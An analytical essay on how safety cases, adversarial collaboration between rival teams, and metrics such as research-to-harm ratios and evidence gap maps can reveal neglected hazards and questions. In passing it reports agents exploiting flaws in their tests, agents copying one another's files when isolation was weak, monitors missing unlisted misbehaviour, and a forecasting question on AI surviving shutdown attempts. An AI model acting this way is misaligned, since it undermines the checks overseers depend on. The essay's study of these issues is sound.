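Many safety cases, the formal arguments that a system is safe enough to use, include the inference that the system is safe because its developers have dealt with each hazard they listed. This follows only if the list is complete.

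Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose making this gap visible. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. A step that goes through a list of hazards therefore needs an extra claim, with its own evidence, that the list is complete. In one of their examples, about testing, the supporting claims are that the method of judging results is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the engineers tested the software they will use. The extra claim is that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests.

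If the developers can't support the extra claim, Bloomfield and Rushby want them to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. During development, the developers might add a claim reading "something missing here" with no evidence behind it. In one example, where the analysts aren't sure they have found every source of doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby add an entry for "other doubts."

They also suggest using exaggerated numbers to find the weakest part of a case, such as 95% confidence for a well-supported claim and 1% for a placeholder. Three independent claims at 95% each have a combined confidence of about 86%. Adding an unsupported claim that the list is complete, at 1%, lowers this to less than 1%. Developers can see from this that more evidence for the first three claims would barely help, but the result should not be read as the probability that the system is safe.

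The natural evidence for completeness is that people searched for more hazards and found none. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a test for how much such evidence is worth, which asks whether it would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this is:

weight = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

The weight of a piece of evidence is (P − Q)/(P + Q), where P is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and Q is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If the list is complete, a further search will find nothing, so P is 1. Suppose a new team with a different method would find a missing hazard 60% of the time. Q is then 0.4, and finding nothing has a weight of 0.43. If the original team repeated its own method and would find a missing hazard only 5% of the time, Q would be 0.95 and the weight would be 0.03. Having copies of one AI model search the list a hundred times could also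 add very little evidence, because their errors are correlated.

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for safety cases is that the developers must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. The developers can consciously accept some known doubts after examining them, but the case fails if there may be doubts they don't know about.

For a new kind of system, that condition looks impossible to satisfy completely, because there may always be such doubts. Limiting the standard to "credible" doubts makes it more practical, but someone then has to judge which unknown doubts are credible. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a systematic, recorded search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. They compare this to the search for hazards, and neither search can be shown to be complete.

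Practice also seems to lag behind their proposal. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar (2025) says that the search for defeaters still has no standard structure. Gohar sorted real examples into seven broad categories that developers could use as a checklist. This should help them avoid repeating known mistakes, but categories drawn from past cases may not cover new ones.

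In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train a leading model with reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability.

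This amounts to admitting that experience with older models may not reveal the hazards of the next one. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead have the developers write this doubt into the argument as a claim that needs evidence.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Some of the measures address known problems, such as models that exploit flaws in their tests. Others could also help with unexpected behaviour, including stronger isolation, records that agents can't alter, and live monitoring that can pause a run before it causes harm. None of the measures in the article is evidence that the list of dangers is complete. The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

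By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, OpenAI suggested focusing on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the requirement.

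Concentrating on monitoring is sensible if nobody can list every danger, because a good monitor might detect behaviour that its designers did not predict. But a monitor that checks only for listed kinds of misbehaviour will have the same gaps as the list. A regulator could check for such gaps by testing the monitor on kinds of misbehaviour that its designers had not seen.

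## Rival teams and adversarial collaboration

A team that expects a model to be safe will tend to design tests it thinks the model will pass, and a rival team that thinks the model is dangerous has more reason to ask what those tests leave out.

In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that theorists don't fully realise how much they choose experiments to suit their own views. Unlike the file drawer problem, in which researchers leave unfavourable results unpublished, this bias enters before the experiments are run, when researchers pick those they expect to support their views. An opponent will push for the experiments they passed over.

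### Kahneman's protocol

Kahneman learned how hard it is to change anyone's mind during a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He designed experiments that she agreed would count against her theory, and the results came out as he had predicted. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why they fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his view and the results went against him, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit."

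He still thought that joint experiments were better than the usual exchange of hostile articles. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol for them:

1. Instead of writing a critique, a researcher proposes a joint study to the person they disagree with. If the differences are deep, the two ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.
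2. They agree on a first test. Each tries to identify results that would change their mind, at least a little, and says in advance how they would interpret an unwelcome result. The arbiter writes this down.
3. They accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another experiment.
4. They publish one article together. The arbiter can write up the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side can add a short discussion if they still disagree.
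5. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.

The method was less new than they believed. Edwin Locke told them he had worked on a similar project with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed with each other, and the journal then printed an *Erratum* (2001).

Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman used the protocol to study a well-known puzzle about Linda, a fictional woman who is bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, though that is impossible. Hertwig suspected that some people misread "and" as including people who are only one or the other, as it can in "friends and colleagues". He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and expected the error to disappear, while Kahneman expected it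 to remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

Students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Different groups judged each one:

| Experiment | Who proposed the design | Other descriptions to judge | Average for "bank tellers" | Average for Hertwig's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 2 | Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | Kahneman | Five, with a ranking first | 14.3 | 22.8 |

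The error disappeared in Hertwig's experiment and returned in Kahneman's. At the end, the two men still disagreed about what the results meant. But they had discovered that the error depended on whether students judged other descriptions at the same time, which they had not set out to test.

### Clark and Tetlock's version

The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since promoted the method through a project at the University of Pennsylvania. In the version Clark (2022) presents in a set of slides, researchers choose a suitable opponent and a moderator both sides trust, define exactly what they disagree about, and preregister the study. Defining the dispute matters because two researchers may seem to disagree only because they use the same word for different things.

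Clark, Tetlock and two co-authors argue in *Keep your enemies close* (2022) that preregistration alone can't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect a favoured theory. An opponent can object to such a definition before the study starts. They want journals to make adversarial collaborations part of peer review, so that these collaborations no longer depend on two rivals happening to volunteer.

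*Assume a can opener*, by Clark, Isch and colleagues, applies adversarial collaboration to large studies that test many experimental conditions at once. Rival teams would have an incentive to find the conditions in which their own theory does better. This is closer to a remedy for poor coverage, because each team would have a reason to test conditions that the other had not.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. No one reported that the results favoured their opponent's view over their own. One arbiter said both sides usually turned out to be "a bit right and a bit wrong in different contexts."

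The participants said more about what they had overlooked. One team found that its own analytical choice had partly caused a contradiction it had been trying to explain. A participant regretted not measuring something that turned out to matter. Several became more sceptical of their field after seeing how easily researchers design experiments to support an argument.

Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Participants also judged the quality of their own work.

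### Two theories of consciousness

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger adversarial test, published in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. It compared two accounts of how brain activity produces experience. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) link consciousness to a network, probably towards the back of the brain, whose parts strongly influence one another. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front.

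Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to agree on the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. They registered all of these in advance and published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The neutral teams then collected and analysed the data, so neither side could adjust the analysis in its own favour.

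The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from GNWT | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | At the back, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the front held little or no information about which way a face was turned |
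| What happens while someone keeps looking? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, while the front responded to the image's appearance but not its disappearance |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and the areas that recognise the image, briefly | The registered measure supported neither theory, though an exploratory one partly fitted GNWT |

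The most serious problem for IIT was the lack of lasting synchronisation, and the most serious for GNWT was the missing response when the image disappeared. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain the missing response, since the electrodes detected strong responses at the front of the brain when the same images appeared.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, and neither side abandoned its theory. Supporters of each theory added their own interpretations, and the 2026 paper *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that GNWT supporters have also published their own reading of the data.

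But the experiment left both sides with questions to answer. Information about a face's orientation faded at the back of the brain after about half a second, although people went on seeing the face. IIT's supporters need to explain how the brain keeps that information. GNWT's supporters need to say whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is aware of or only abstract features such as category. The neutral researchers also found that they had no agreed way to combine evidence from different kinds of brain recording. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes later plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

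### Forecasters who disagree about AI

Some disputes are about events that nobody can bring about in an experiment. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a project from April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%.

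The participants discussed their reasons and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most. They concentrated on questions that events would settle by 2030. Neither group moved much towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20.

One likely reason is that people who already expect a particular answer learn little from getting it. Another is that the evidence that would matter most to the sceptics may not arrive by 2030.

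The exercise did show that the two groups disagreed less about whether AI could eventually do great harm than about how soon and how complete that harm might be. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

They also produced questions that other people could investigate, such as whether an AI system would be able to copy itself across servers and survive attempts to shut it down. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong couldn't tell whether this required only several copies that could restart one another or required breaking into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder. Two forecasters could give different answers because they had read the question differently.

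The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The project had only 22 participants, so its results may not apply to other people who disagree about AI. The results are consistent with the survey of scientists, in which rivals often clarified a dispute without resolving it.

### Why a field needs competing programmes

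The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought such stubbornness was a normal part of science. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described a research programme as a "hard core" of central ideas surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers usually change an assumption and keep the core. Supporters of IIT, for example, could place the conscious network in a different part of the brain without abandoning the theory's mathematics, which the *Nature* experiment did not test directly.

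Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes led to new predictions, some of which succeeded, and degenerating if researchers only patched it after each failure. He argued that scientists give up a programme when a rival does better, so one failed experiment is seldom enough. Researchers in a field with only one programme may therefore never learn how weak that programme is. He also wanted scientists to be patient with young programmes, which usually start with many problems. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that this advice gives scientists little guidance without a time limit, because a degenerating programme might always recover.

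In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher worked out how many people should work on each approach to a problem. Suppose there are ten researchers, with a 60% chance that only method A can solve the problem and a 30% chance that only method B can. If n people work on A, their chance of success is 60% × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). The formula for B is the same, with 30% in place of 60%. If all ten choose A because it looks better, the chance of a solution is about 60%. If six choose A and four choose B, it is about 87%.

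Each researcher might still want to choose A, but Kitcher pointed out that wanting credit can push some of them towards B. If the people on the successful method share the credit equally, each of ten people on A can expect 6% of it, while a lone researcher who switches to B can expect 15%. People would keep switching until seven were on A and three on B, and the chance of a solution would then be about 86%, almost as high as under the best plan.

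The example assumes that the researchers know the odds and that B gets the same credit if it succeeds. An agent that earns its reward by raising a benchmark score has no such reason to choose a neglected method. A laboratory could solve this by assigning some of its agents to B, a more direct solution than a university could use.

Kevin Zollman, whose simulation Holman and Bruner adapted, asked how much rival researchers should tell one another. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) he used the example of stomach ulcers. Some early researchers suspected that bacteria caused them, but a large 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most scientists dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel prize for showing that a bacterium was involved. The 1954 result was wrong, but because it was widely known, few people continued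 the work that would have corrected it.

Suppose four teams test a treatment that works 55% of the time against an old one known to work 50% of the time. Each team tries the new treatment on ten patients and drops it if fewer than five recover, which has a 26% chance of happening. If the teams work separately, there is only about a 0.5% chance that all four drop the treatment, so at least one will almost certainly keep testing it. If they pool their results immediately and drop it when fewer than half of the 40 patients recover, there is a 21% chance that they all stop, and then they would not collect the further evidence that could show they were wrong.

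Zollman found that groups were more likely to reach the truth, but took longer, when their members communicated less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows that this holds mainly for hard problems, where the difference between the options is small and each study is weak. For easier problems, sharing everything is faster and about as reliable. Safety research probably includes both kinds of problem.

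Zollman's result suggests it would be sensible for rival safety teams to develop their own questions and early results separately, then meet to agree on a joint test. If they met first, one team might persuade the other to drop a question before either had investigated it properly.

### What 150 agents did with the same question

Agents are attractive as rivals because they are cheap and a laboratory can decide what each of them sees. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) tested how much agents disagree when nobody tells them to. In the experiment, 150 Claude agents, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, each tested six hypotheses about how trading in one large American investment fund had changed between 2015 and 2024. The data contained about seven billion records of trades and price quotes. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. In the human study it imitated, 164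 teams together did about 27 years' worth of work.

The agents worked in three stages:

| Stage | What the agents saw | What happened to their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the data and instructions | The range covering the middle half of estimates was 0.4 to 10.7 percentage points a year wide, depending on the hypothesis |
| 2 | Written reviews by AI | 42% of agents changed their measure, but the spread hardly changed |
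| 3 | The five highest-rated reports | The spread fell by 80–99% among agents who converged on the same kind of measure |

The agents disagreed mostly because the hypotheses could be tested with different measures. For trading volume, agents who counted the money that changed hands found that it rose about 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be correct if the price of a share rose. A reader who saw only one report would not have known that the answer depended on the meaning of "volume".

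The reviews in stage 2 didn't help the agents settle such questions. On the volume hypothesis, 41% of agents moved towards the middle estimate and 40% moved away from it. In stage 3 many agents copied. 87% of those measuring volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those measuring it in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the switches.

These agents changed their methods too easily, unlike the human adversaries in the earlier cases, who changed their minds very little. If a laboratory let rival agents read one another's work early, their disagreement might disappear before anyone learned from it. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents found and copied one another's files, so a laboratory would have to enforce the separation itself.

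The agents also missed some options that people use. All 150 chose the same basic method, fitting a trend line to the data, while 58% of teams in the human study worked with relative changes. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may explain part of the difference.

Using different models increased the variety of methods. Most Sonnet agents (87%) measured market efficiency with one family of measures, while every Opus agent used another. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A rival team built on a different company's model is therefore more likely to question a choice that the first team takes for granted.

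These agents were independent analysts with no opposing theories to defend. Miao and colleagues showed that opposing personas can push agents towards opposite conclusions, but each of their agents worked alone. Neither experiment examined whether two agents with opposing views could agree in advance on a fair test.

Gao and Xiao used what they had learned to design a system in which agents check one another without having to agree. One agent lists the choices a published paper's researchers could have made. A second agent rejects the invalid ones before anyone sees a result, and other agents run the remaining analyses and check the code. Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, at $28 to $96 per paper. The first agent listed 1,857 choices in total, and the second rejected 281.

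The share of the remaining analyses that supported a paper's published conclusion ranged from none, in two papers, to 78% for one outcome in another. The original papers did not discuss most of the choices that could most easily overturn their conclusions. This is a strict test, and some alternatives may be worse than the published analysis. The system is good at finding neglected analyses, but it starts from a question that researchers have already chosen.

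### What opponents may both miss

Rivals can share a blind spot. For much of the twentieth century, doctors argued about whether stress or stomach acid caused ulcers, and few on either side looked for bacteria. Suppose each of two safety teams overlooks 30% of the dangers in a new model. If their oversights are independent, both teams will miss only 9% of the dangers. But if 20% of the dangers are invisible to both teams, and their other oversights are independent, both will miss about 21%.

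The shared portion is probably larger when both teams use the same model, because copies of a model tend to make the same errors. Telling one copy to be optimistic and another to be pessimistic may change how they interpret a result without changing which dangers they can think of. The market study suggests that using different companies' models would help, but those models also learn from much of the same text.

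The two sides may also depend on the same funder. In the antipsychotic trials, competing companies paid for studies that contradicted one another, so readers could see that something was wrong. When a laboratory pays one team to defend its model and another to criticise it, the teams' interests are not opposed in the same way. If both know that the release is six weeks away, they may avoid proposing a year-long study. An outside body could choose and pay the critics. An independent arbiter could also hold the data and have the right to publish, as Kahneman's protocol allows.

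Some disputes are also unsuitable for a joint test. Heterodox Academy's guide for academics, *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship*, warns that the method is less likely to work when people disagree about values or what counts as valid evidence. Two teams might agree that a model deceives one user in 10,000 and still disagree about whether to release it. One participant in the survey by Isch and colleagues disliked the assumption that an argument has exactly two sides. If a field organises its research around one famous dispute, a third position may get little attention.

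Even well-matched opponents usually test a question that at least one of them has raised. Hertwig and Kahneman looked at something they hadn't planned to study because, by luck, their first experiment gave odd results. Two safety teams that argue only about short conversations could finish an excellent joint study without covering tasks that last for days.

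## Ways to measure which questions are neglected

Someone outside a dispute between rival teams could count the studies on each topic, compare the counts with some standard of how many there should be, and notice a question that both teams have missed. Researchers have developed several ways of doing this, mostly in medicine and biology. Some can reveal a gap that no group has complained about, which a list of undone science can't.

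### Comparing research with harm

The simplest measure divides a topic's share of research by its share of harm:

research-to-harm ratio = topic's share of research / topic's share of harm

One way to measure neglect is to divide a topic's share of research by its share of harm. A ratio below 1 means the topic gets less research than its share of harm would suggest. Health researchers usually measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

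*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) compares the harm from 134 diseases in 2010 with the number of papers published about them from 2010 to 2014. Diseases that do more harm per person in rich countries, such as colon cancer and Alzheimer's disease, accounted for 13% of the harm and 34% of the papers, a papers-to-harm ratio of 2.6. Diseases found almost entirely in poorer countries, such as malaria, accounted for 14% of the harm and 4% of the papers, a ratio of about 0.3. The team describes the difference as tenfold.

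Part of the reason is where scientists work. High-income countries produced about 80% of the papers but suffered only 10% of the harm. They devoted only 3% of their papers to the diseases of poorer countries, yet produced 58% of all papers on those diseases. Low-income countries devoted 36% of their papers to the same diseases but produced only 6% of the papers on them.

In *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (2014), Evans, Shim and Ioannidis used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with another, to test whether the worldwide harm from each of 111 conditions predicted the number of papers about it in the following year. Worldwide harm explained none of the variation in the number of papers.

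The size of the treatment market did predict the number of papers. The team estimated each disease's market by multiplying the DALYs lost in each country by income per person, then adding the results. A million DALYs would count as $50 billion in a country where income is $50,000 per person, and as $2 billion where it is $2,000. Each extra $10 billion went with 3.6% more papers and 5.2% more randomised clinical trials. Much of this association disappeared when the team allowed for broad categories of disease, so the market figure may partly reflect which kinds of disease rich countries have.

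The abstract also reports that conditions causing more harm worldwide received significantly fewer papers of every type. In the detailed results, that link is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only for clinical trials. The safer conclusion is that conditions causing more harm worldwide did not receive more papers.

Researchers published more about the conditions that did more harm in their own countries, with 74% more papers for each extra 10 million DALYs a country lost to a condition. Each country's priorities could therefore look sensible to its own scientists while the world neglected malaria.

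Research can become better matched to harm from disease even if researchers don't change what they study. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts*, linked 8.6 million papers to estimates of harm from 1999 to 2021. The mismatch between research and harm fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. The team then recalculated the trend with each disease's share of research held at its 1999 level, and got almost the same result. The mismatch had shrunk because infectious diseases were doing less harm, while scientists had hardly changed their priorities.

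Suppose a disease receives 10% of research and causes 40% of harm. If vaccination cuts its share of harm to 20%, the ratio of its research share to its harm share doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 without any additional research.

Research can shift quickly in an emergency. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes COVID-19, accounted for 3% of disease research in 2019 and 12–14% in 2020 and 2021. Apart from the pandemic, Schmallenbach and colleagues found no sign that research followed changes in the harm diseases cause, even after ten years.

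### When a low ratio is reasonable

The ratio can mislead when people already know how to prevent the harm. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* gives the figures for five eye conditions:

| Condition | Share of harm | Share of papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive disorders, such as short sight | 45.4% | 23.2% | 0.5 |
| Cataract | 44.7% | 29.8% | 0.7 |
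| Trachoma | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.3 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| Glaucoma | 5.2% | 30.6% | 5.9 |

By this measure, short sight is the most neglected and glaucoma the least. But glasses correct most short sight, and surgeons can replace a lens clouded by cataract. Much of the remaining harm is to people who can't get glasses or surgery. Doctors can slow glaucoma but can't restore the sight it has destroyed, so a new study of glaucoma may be more useful than a new study of lenses.

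Yegros-Yegros and colleagues make the same point about complications of childbirth, some of which doctors can already treat where care is good. They don't think research should match harm exactly. Schmallenbach and colleagues call the idea that it should a "normative principle", meaning a view about what ought to happen.

Different measures of research can also give very different results. *How does academia respond to the burden of infectious and parasitic disease?* notes that earlier studies had used papers, funding or clinical trials. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses account for about 60% of spending on health research, but the 23 large drug companies they examined wrote or funded at most 24,000 of about 600,000 health papers a year, or 4%. Counting papers would therefore miss much of what companies study.

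The ratio also needs a measure or at least an estimate of harm. An unreleased AI model has caused no harm to the public, so a laboratory would have to use forecasts.

### Maps of the evidence

An evidence gap map is a grid that shows how many studies exist on each combination of treatment and outcome. Researchers usually put treatments or policies in the rows and outcomes in the columns. They search the literature, assign each study to its cells, and mark the number of studies with bubbles of different sizes. An empty cell means the search found no study of that combination.

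The method needs no estimate of harm. A map of research on ways to help people sleep might show 60 studies of how sleeping pills affect the time taken to fall asleep, but none of how they affect the risk of falls at night. A reader could see the gap at once, even if all 60 studies were excellent.

A cell may be empty because researchers have neglected the combination or because the combination makes no sense. A full cell can also mislead if the 60 studies are small or all lasted a week. Some maps use colours to show the type of study, which partly helps.

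Researchers choose the row and column headings of an evidence and gap map before they search for studies. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* calls this choice the most important part of the work, and often the most difficult. The headings also determine which studies the researchers look for, so a poor choice affects both the grid and what goes into it.

Different teams have given this decision to very different people:

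| Map | Where the rows and columns came from, or who advised on them |
|---|---|
| Child well-being in poorer countries | Documents from UNICEF, the WHO and Save the Children, then an advisory board and a workshop |
| Clinical research in Chile | For the rows, health ministry guidelines, review groups at Cochrane and the medicines regulator's authorisations |
| Patients' comfort | Three specialists in Comfort Theory, including its founder |
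| Domestic abuse and mothers in or leaving prison | A literature review, policy documents and advisers from charities, a women's alliance, a funder and the justice ministry |
| Mental health of young people who have been in care | Two groups of young people with experience of care, and managers of fostering services |

*Megamap of systematic reviews and evidence and gap maps*, the plan for the child well-being map, says that the team tested the grid on studies from an existing database, then asked experts at the workshop to sort papers into its categories. These tests can reveal confusing headings or papers that fit no category, but they can't reveal a missing row if nobody has written a paper that would belong in it.

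Official sources can leave out whole kinds of treatment. *Mapping Chilean clinical research* takes its rows for drugs from the medicines regulator's authorisations, so a promising drug that nobody had submitted to the regulator might have no row. *Interventions and practices using Comfort Theory of Kolcaba to promote adults’ comfort* has a narrower purpose, and it makes sense to ask the theory's founder what belongs in it, but the map is unlikely to show that a different theory would help patients more.

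The people consulted also influence what counts as an outcome. *Interventions targeting the mental health and wellbeing of care-experienced children* reports that the groups wanted the review to concentrate on well-being and suicide. The advisers listed in *Domestic abuse interventions for mothers in or exiting prison* know the subject professionally, but the list doesn't identify any of them as a mother who has been in prison. Such a mother might have suggested a column the others didn't think of. The advisory group for *Healthcare Service Interventions to Improve the Healthcare Outcomes of Hospitalised Patients*, a plan for a map about patients with extreme obesity, includes consumers as well as health workers.

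### Asking people which questions matter

A priority-setting partnership starts with people's questions instead of a grid. The best-known organiser is the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to discuss one condition at a time.

A steering group first surveys these people about the questions they want research to answer. The organisers merge similar questions and remove those that research has already answered. Participants then vote on a shorter list, and a final workshop ranks the questions and usually publishes a top ten.

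If many patients with arthritis ask how to cope with tiredness, and the organisers find no good trials of this, the partnership has found a gap. A map with rows from treatment guidelines and columns for pain and movement might have had no row or column for tiredness.

The result depends on who answers the survey. People who are very ill, don't speak the main language or distrust hospitals may not reply. A top-ten list also doesn't show how much more important the first question is than the tenth, or whether the eleventh was almost as important as the tenth.

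Participants can only ask about things they have noticed. Users of an AI system could report that it flatters them or makes mistakes at work, but they would be much less likely to report that it had deceived them. A partnership could therefore find neglected questions about everyday use, but a laboratory would need another way to find questions about hidden behaviour.

### Why thousands of genes get little attention

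Researchers can also analyse the literature to find which items in a field get few papers, and why. Human genetics suits this method because it has a nearly complete list of about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues reported that 5% of the genes they studied accounted for half of the papers. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

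The team collected 430 facts about each gene, such as its length, how active it is in different tissues, and how harmful its loss is. They trained a program on 90% of the genes, then used it to predict the number of papers about each of the remaining 10%, and repeated this at least 400 times. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Fifteen of the 430 facts were enough for a correlation of about 0.6.

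Scientists had already suspected that these 15 properties affected how easy a gene was to study with older methods. For example, a gene that is active in many tissues is easier to detect. Adding the number of papers about similar genes in animals such as mice and flies raised the correlation to 0.87. How much attention a human gene gets therefore depends heavily on what was easy to study decades ago, much as the topics that attract AI tools depend partly on which data already exist.

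This would be harmless if the easy genes were also the important ones, and to some extent they are. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied ones to show signs of importance, such as a link with a human trait, but they received about 13 times as much attention. If attention should be proportional to these signs, the most-studied genes got roughly three or four times too much.

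Links to disease did little to explain funding either. The team used genes' basic properties and the history of research on similar genes to predict how the US National Institutes of Health divided its money among genes, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual funding. Adding 3,176 facts about the genes' links with disease raised the correlation only to 0.73.

One neglected gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic link with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. It also appeared often in large experiments that looked for changes in gene activity, but nobody followed it up until shortly before the study.

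Lack of data no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Stoeger and colleagues found no full publication on 27% of the genes, but for 83% of those, they found existing data that could help someone start studying them. They estimated that studying every gene sufficiently would take at least five decades at the current rate.

### Where the neglected genes drop out

Counting papers shows that a topic is neglected but not at what stage of research it is dropped. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for that stage in experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed activity in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them.

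The small number of named genes is weak evidence by itself. An abstract has room for only a few names, and a list of 18,295 covers most human genes, so being on it is little reason to think a gene matters. The choice of genes is more informative. The 161 that scientists named were much better studied than the others, even when the team picked one gene at random from each title or abstract. Later papers that cited the experiments also concentrated mostly on well-studied genes.

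Richardson and colleagues found that, since 2001, papers about a single gene have tended to receive more citations when the gene is less studied. In the large experiments, naming an unfamiliar gene made no clear difference to citations, so scientists had little risk of losing them. Scientists may nonetheless avoid unfamiliar genes because they expect fewer citations.

Some neglect may have good reasons. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, compared 500 of the most-studied genes with a sample from the less-studied half. The less-studied genes were typically about a quarter as active and more often limited to particular tissues. They also tended to be evolutionarily younger and to have changed more between humans and macaques, which suggests that some matter less for survival. A gene may therefore have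 few studies because it is hard to study, because it is less important, or because researchers habitually study other genes.

Both analyses left out some of the most neglected genes, even though a list of all the genes was available. Stoeger and colleagues included only genes with at least one paper, and Eswaran and colleagues' sample of less-studied genes included only those with at least ten.

### Counting AI safety papers

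Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, applied this kind of analysis to AI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, all with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used keyword searches and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. Another model then sorted the papers into eight categories by title and abstract.

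Company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Companies gave low priority to research on the risks of released products throughout the period. The clearest decline was in their work on ethics and bias.

The team also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to eight areas where released systems could do serious harm, including medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

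That search probably missed some relevant work. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract contained words such as "hospital" or "clinician", so a study of patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms could go uncounted. Eight small categories also can't include every problem that appears after release.

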